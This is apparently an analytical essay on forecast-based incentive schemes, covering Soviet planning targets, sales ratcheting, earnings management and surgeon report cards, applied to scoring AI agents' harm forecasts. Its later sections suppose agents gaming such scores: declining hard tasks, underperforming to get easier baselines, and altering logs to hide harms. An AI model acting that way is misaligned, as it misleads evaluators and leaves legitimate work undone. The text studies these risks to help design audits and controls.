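Each tonne promised earns β, each tonne produced beyond the promise earns α, and each tonne short of the promise costs γ. The rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. Official standards required α to be at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it.

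For example, the rates might be 7, 10 and 13 roubles per tonne, with a tentative target of 90 tonnes and a bonus of 500 roubles for meeting it. A manager who knows the factory will produce 110 tonnes would then get 700 roubles for announcing 110, but 670 for announcing either 100 or 120.

When output is uncertain, let s be the chance of falling short of the target. Raising the target by one tonne gains β − α if the factory meets it and loses γ − β if it doesn't. The manager should keep raising the target until these balance:

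(1 − s)(β − α) = s(γ − β), so s = (β − α)/(γ − α).

With rates of 7, 10 and 13, s is one half, so the manager announces the median. If the manager thinks output is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 tonnes, the median is 100 tonnes. Raising γ to 22 cuts s to 0.2 and the target to 88 tonnes. By setting the rates, the planners can therefore choose which percentile of the manager's beliefs about output they learn.

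A manager who has announced 100 tonnes and is on course for 110 might be tempted to stop at 100. Rearranging the formula shows why this doesn't pay:

bonus = constant + βy − forecast loss.

The forecast loss is β − α for each tonne above the target and γ − β for each tonne below it. The manager faces the same trade-off as an agent that weighs the value of a task against its forecast loss. Stopping at 100 saves 30 in forecast loss but gives up 100 of the output-based part of the bonus. As long as α is positive, the manager never gains by holding back.

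The manager can still gain by choosing a more predictable way of working. With output spread evenly from 80 to 120 tonnes, the average forecast loss is 30 roubles, so the average bonus equals the bonus for a guaranteed 97 tonnes. A manager would switch to a method that always produces 98. Whether that counts as retreat depends on the rates. Weitzman recommends setting β to the social value of a promised unit, α to the value of an unexpected one, and γ to the cost of delivering a unit less than promised. With those rates, the 30 roubles measure real disruption to other factories, and switching is the better choice. Weitzman found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed what the rates should be.

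Managers can also meet a target through extra effort. If the effort of making up a missing tonne is as bad for the manager as losing 11 roubles, the manager prefers it to the penalty of 13, so 11 replaces γ in the formula. The manager then announces 110 tonnes and works harder whenever output would otherwise fall short, which is three quarters of the time. The target becomes much more accurate because the manager acts to meet it, as with Oka's photographers, but here the planners also get more output.

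*Participative Budgeting* (Chow, Cooper and Waller, 1988) tested a truth-inducing pay scheme in the laboratory. Participants helped set a target for a production task and then did the task. Compared with a scheme that encouraged low targets, truth-inducing pay significantly reduced the gap between expected performance and the target, but only when participants knew more about their own ability than their superior did.

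### When good results raise the next target

Weitzman's analysis assumes that managers ignore the effect of this year's output on later targets. If planners respond to ten extra tonnes by raising the next tentative target by ten, without raising the bonus for meeting it, the manager gains 70 roubles this year but loses 100 next year, and so again earns more by holding back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The reform was meant to weaken it by fixing targets and rates for five years at a time, but Weitzman didn't yet know whether planners would keep them fixed. He returned to the effect in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980).

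A Chilean drinks company provides some of the best field evidence. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, studied its sales force, whose pay depended roughly half on sales relative to monthly goals. Until August 2016, supervisors in some units set the goals as they liked, and some raised them much more than others after good months. The company then moved these units to a fixed formula:

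goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year.

So some salespeople faced less ratcheting than before and others faced more. By comparing how their sales changed, Bojilov and colleagues estimate that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19%, and that removing it altogether would raise them by 34–39%. They treat the second estimate as an upper bound because no company can credibly promise to ignore past results. The formula itself ratchets goals considerably, because its weights add up to 1 and an extra sale today therefore adds one sale in total to goals over the next year.

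Under the formula, daily sales also slowed as people approached their monthly goals. A person's daily sales were 11.8% lower at 90–100% of the goal than below 80%, and 27.0% lower beyond 120%. Commissions stop rising at 125% of the goal, which could explain some of the slowdown beyond 120%. Customers who stocked up early in the month may also have needed less later. The reorganisation is therefore stronger evidence than the daily pattern.

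The ratchet effect doesn't always appear. Bojilov and colleagues cite a study of farm contracts that found none, and suggest that competition may be the reason. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments that found large ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it.

A target can also become more accurate when managers stop trying to beat it. Anderson, Dekker and Sedatole (2010), in *An Empirical Examination of Goals and Performance-to-Goal*, followed 61 US stores over ten quarters as their owner introduced bonuses based on goals that managers helped to set. The goals fell and predicted sales better. Part of the improvement came from new information in the goals, and part from managers "meeting but not beating" them. Scoring accuracy alone would reward both. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argues that paying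 people relative to a target leads them to manipulate both the target and the result.

### Earnings adjusted to match a forecast

Executives who forecast their company's earnings have some discretion over the figure they later report. For example, they estimate how many customers will fail to pay. Researchers look for this discretion in abnormal accruals, the part of the difference between reported profit and cash flow that the state of the business doesn't explain.

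Kasznik (1999), in *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management*, proposed that managers adjust earnings towards their own annual forecasts because they fear lawsuits and a reputation for inaccuracy. Both are probably worse for managers who forecast too high than for those who forecast too low. Kasznik found that companies whose earnings fell short of their own forecasts had made accounting choices that increased reported income.

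These managers change the result to fit their forecast, whereas an agent that retreats chooses an action whose result is easy to forecast. But an agent that can alter its own log could do what the managers do. For example, the uninformed attempter could state a risk of 0.01 every time, cause its usual 300 harms in 1,000 tasks and hide 290 of them. Its record would then show 10 harms and a Brier score of 0.0099, the same as the refuser's. Its coverage would still be 1, so it would look excellent rather than timid. Even a small audit would expose it, because an evaluator who independently checked 20 of its tasks would expect to find about six harms.

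Companies that forecast their earnings don't always manipulate them more. Call, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management*, compared companies that forecast quarterly earnings with similar companies that did not. The forecasters had smaller abnormal accruals, and regular forecasters had smaller ones than less regular forecasters. Companies that issued only annual forecasts showed no difference from matched companies. Kasznik's finding concerns companies that missed their forecasts, whereas this comparison averages over all companies, so the two needn't conflict. Companies also chose whether to forecast, and matching can't remove every difference between those that did and those that didn't.

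A manager who can revise the forecast has less need to adjust the result. Companies in Japan are effectively required to publish forecasts, and Kato, Skinner and Kunimura (2009) found in *Management Forecasts in Japan* that managers forecast too high at first and revise downwards during the year. An evaluator who scored only the last forecast would miss this early optimism.

Some managers change how they run the business to reach an earnings target. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found evidence that companies avoid reporting annual losses by offering discounts, producing too much and cutting optional spending. Overproduction spreads fixed costs over more units, which lowers the reported cost of each unit sold. The evidence that companies do this to meet analysts' forecasts was weaker. Cutting research to protect this year's profit comes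 closer to retreat, since it gives up an uncertain but possibly valuable project. Call and colleagues cite a study in which frequent forecasters invested less in research and development than occasional ones. In their own data, however, companies that issued forecasts manipulated real activities less than companies that did not.

### Heart surgeons and published death rates

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania published similar figures in November of that year. These "report cards" could help patients find good surgeons, but they also gave surgeons a reason to avoid patients who might die.

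*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared changes in these two states with changes elsewhere from 1987 to 1994, using insurance records for most elderly Americans treated for heart attacks or given bypass surgery. Surgeons usually plan bypass operations in advance and can turn patients away, but hospitals have little control over which heart attack patients arrive because heart attacks are emergencies. If the report cards led surgeons to turn away sicker patients, bypass patients should have become healthier while heart attack patients did not.

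That is what happened. Bypass patients in the two states became 4–5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, as measured by hospital spending and days in hospital over the previous year. Heart attack patients did not become healthier. Only those who had not been in hospital the year before became slightly more likely to have bypass surgery.

The table gives the estimated effects of the report cards on patients' health, in percentage points. The ranges cover two assumptions about when New York's report cards took effect.

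| Patients | Deaths within a year | Readmissions for heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | −1.17 to −1.02 | +0.14 to +0.31 |
| All heart attack patients | +0.45 | +0.50 to +0.54 |
| Heart attack, in hospital the year before | +0.35 to +0.82 | +2.07 to +2.12 |
| Heart attack, not in hospital the year before | +0.13 to +0.37 | −0.20 to −0.18 |

Among patients who had bypass surgery, deaths fell by about one percentage point. Among all heart attack patients, deaths did not fall and may have risen, although the estimated increase is barely distinguishable from zero. The evidence on heart failure is stronger, with readmissions rising by about 2.1 percentage points among the sicker patients, compared with an overall rate of 9.4% in 1994. An evaluator who tracks only the harm rate among an agent's attempts would be misled in the same way as someone who looks only at bypass patients.

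Dranove and colleagues cite two more favourable studies, by Hannan and by Peterson, which found that care in New York improved dramatically. Peterson estimated that deaths within 30 days fell by 0.7 points. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall when they counted only bypass patients, but they attribute it to healthier patients rather than better surgery. Some of the improvement may still be real, because other work found that poorly rated hospitals changed their methods and highly rated ones gained patients.

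Survey results also conflict. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier bypass candidates because of the report cards, while other surveys found little effect on decisions. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) concluded that public reporting modestly improves some outcomes and may also lead surgeons to avoid high-risk cases. The review did not formally assess the quality of the studies it covered, so it can't establish the size of either effect.

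The main weakness of the analysis by Dranove and colleagues is that only two states had these report cards, so anything else that changed there at the same time could account for part of the difference. When they used only neighbouring states for comparison, the selection of healthier patients still appeared, but the increase in hospital spending was no longer statistically clear. Their data also end within four years of the first report card, before weak surgeons had much time to improve or leave.

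Turning a patient away can be the right decision. After the report cards, teaching hospitals in the two states treated sicker heart attack patients, which suggests that some difficult cases went to hospitals better able to handle them. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) notes that patients and surgeons choose each other, which makes the two choices hard to separate.

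### What risk adjustment can and can't correct

New York and Pennsylvania adjusted their figures for patients' recorded characteristics, such as age and other illnesses. Like a hazard-specific baseline, this adjustment compares deaths among a surgeon's patients with the number expected for those patients. A surgeon then gains nothing on average by choosing patients whose records indicate low risk.

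The adjustment becomes unreliable when the surgeon sees something the record omits. Two patients may both be recorded as diabetic although one is much sicker. Suppose that, within one category in the record, half the patients have a 2% chance of dying in surgery and half have a 6% chance. The adjustment gives an expected death rate of 4%. A surgeon who can tell the two groups apart and operates only on the healthier one will have half the expected number of deaths, with no improvement in skill.

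If every surgeon turns away the sicker half of patients, analysts who update the risk adjustment with recent data will expect only 2% of surgical patients to die. Surgeons who select patients then no longer look better than average, but the sicker half still go without surgery. A surgeon who continues to accept everyone now has twice the expected number of deaths. More detailed records would help only if they included the information surgeons use to choose patients.

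Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even if they had no private information. Weak surgeons may do almost as well as strong ones on healthy patients, so choosing healthy patients makes weak surgeons harder to identify. Sick patients' results may also be less predictable, and a surgeon may fear a few unlucky deaths more than they value a few lucky survivals.

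The effect of luck depends on which figure the state publishes. With perfect risk adjustment, 100 operations at a 2% risk have an expected two deaths and a standard deviation of 1.4. At a 10% risk, the expected number is ten and the standard deviation is 3. If the state publishes actual minus expected deaths, a surgeon's figure varies about twice as much with the sicker patients. If it publishes actual deaths divided by expected deaths, the standard deviation is 0.7 for the healthier patients and 0.3 for the sicker ones, so a surgeon who avoids sick patients is more likely to get a bad ratio by chance.

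Britain's heart surgeons at first published less detail. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate* describes a 2003 report in which their professional society stated only whether each surgeon's death rate fell within 99.99% confidence limits around the national average. With an average death rate of 2%, a surgeon with 100 operations would fall outside those limits only after about ten deaths. Most surgeons would therefore have little to gain from turning away one risky patient, but patients would learn little about which surgeons were better. *The Guardian* later obtained and published surgeons' individual figures.

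Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness, whether or not they had surgery. California and Wisconsin did this for heart attacks, and the study found no robust evidence of selection there. This is only weak support for the suggestion, because those report cards used less detailed data and may have had little influence on surgeons. An evaluator can apply the same principle to an agent by counting the results of every task it receives, including what happens after it declines.

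### Applying this to software agents

The sizes of these effects don't apply to AI agents. Surgeons worry about their reputations and managers about lawsuits, while an agent's behaviour depends on what its training rewarded. We can't use a 19% change in Chilean beer and soft drink sales to estimate how many tasks an agent would abandon for a better forecast score.

The ratchet effect could carry over if developers base an agent's targets on its own past. Suppose they measure its skill each month against a baseline that always forecasts the previous month's harm rate. An agent that cuts its harm rate on every task from 0.3 to 0.1, and forecasts this correctly, has a skill of 0.31 in the first month and 0 from then on. If training rewards skill over many months, an agent could gain by improving slowly, or by causing more harm now to get an easier baseline later. Fixing the baseline in advance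 removes this incentive, as the five-year Soviet targets were meant to do. The incentive is also absent if the agent is trained only on separate tasks and has no stake in later ones.

Private information may also cause an evaluator less trouble with agents than with surgeons. A surgeon's impression that a patient is frail may not appear in the insurance records, but developers can store every file and message that an agent has read. Another model can then estimate the hazard from the same material, though the agent may still notice something that the other model misses.

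The biggest advantage of testing an agent rather than people is that an evaluator can restore the starting conditions and run the same task again. Dranove and colleagues could not observe the same patient with and without a report card, so they had to compare whole states. An evaluator can give an agent the same 1,000 tasks twice and tell it only once that its forecasts will be scored. If the agent attempts all 500 low-hazard tasks without the announcement and 400 with it, that is strong evidence that the announcement caused the retreat, provided that repeated runs under the same conditions differ much less. The evaluator can also have the agent attempt a declined task twenty times in a sandbox. This would cause about two harms if the task's hazard is 0.1 and ten if it is 0.5, which is usually enough to tell whether declining was prudent.

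Developers can't detect everything that training has changed by rerunning a finished agent. If the agent learned to decline difficult tasks while developers rewarded its forecasts, it may decline them whether or not anyone mentions a score. To detect this change, developers need a second agent with the same training except for the forecast reward, like the control in Hathidara's experiment.
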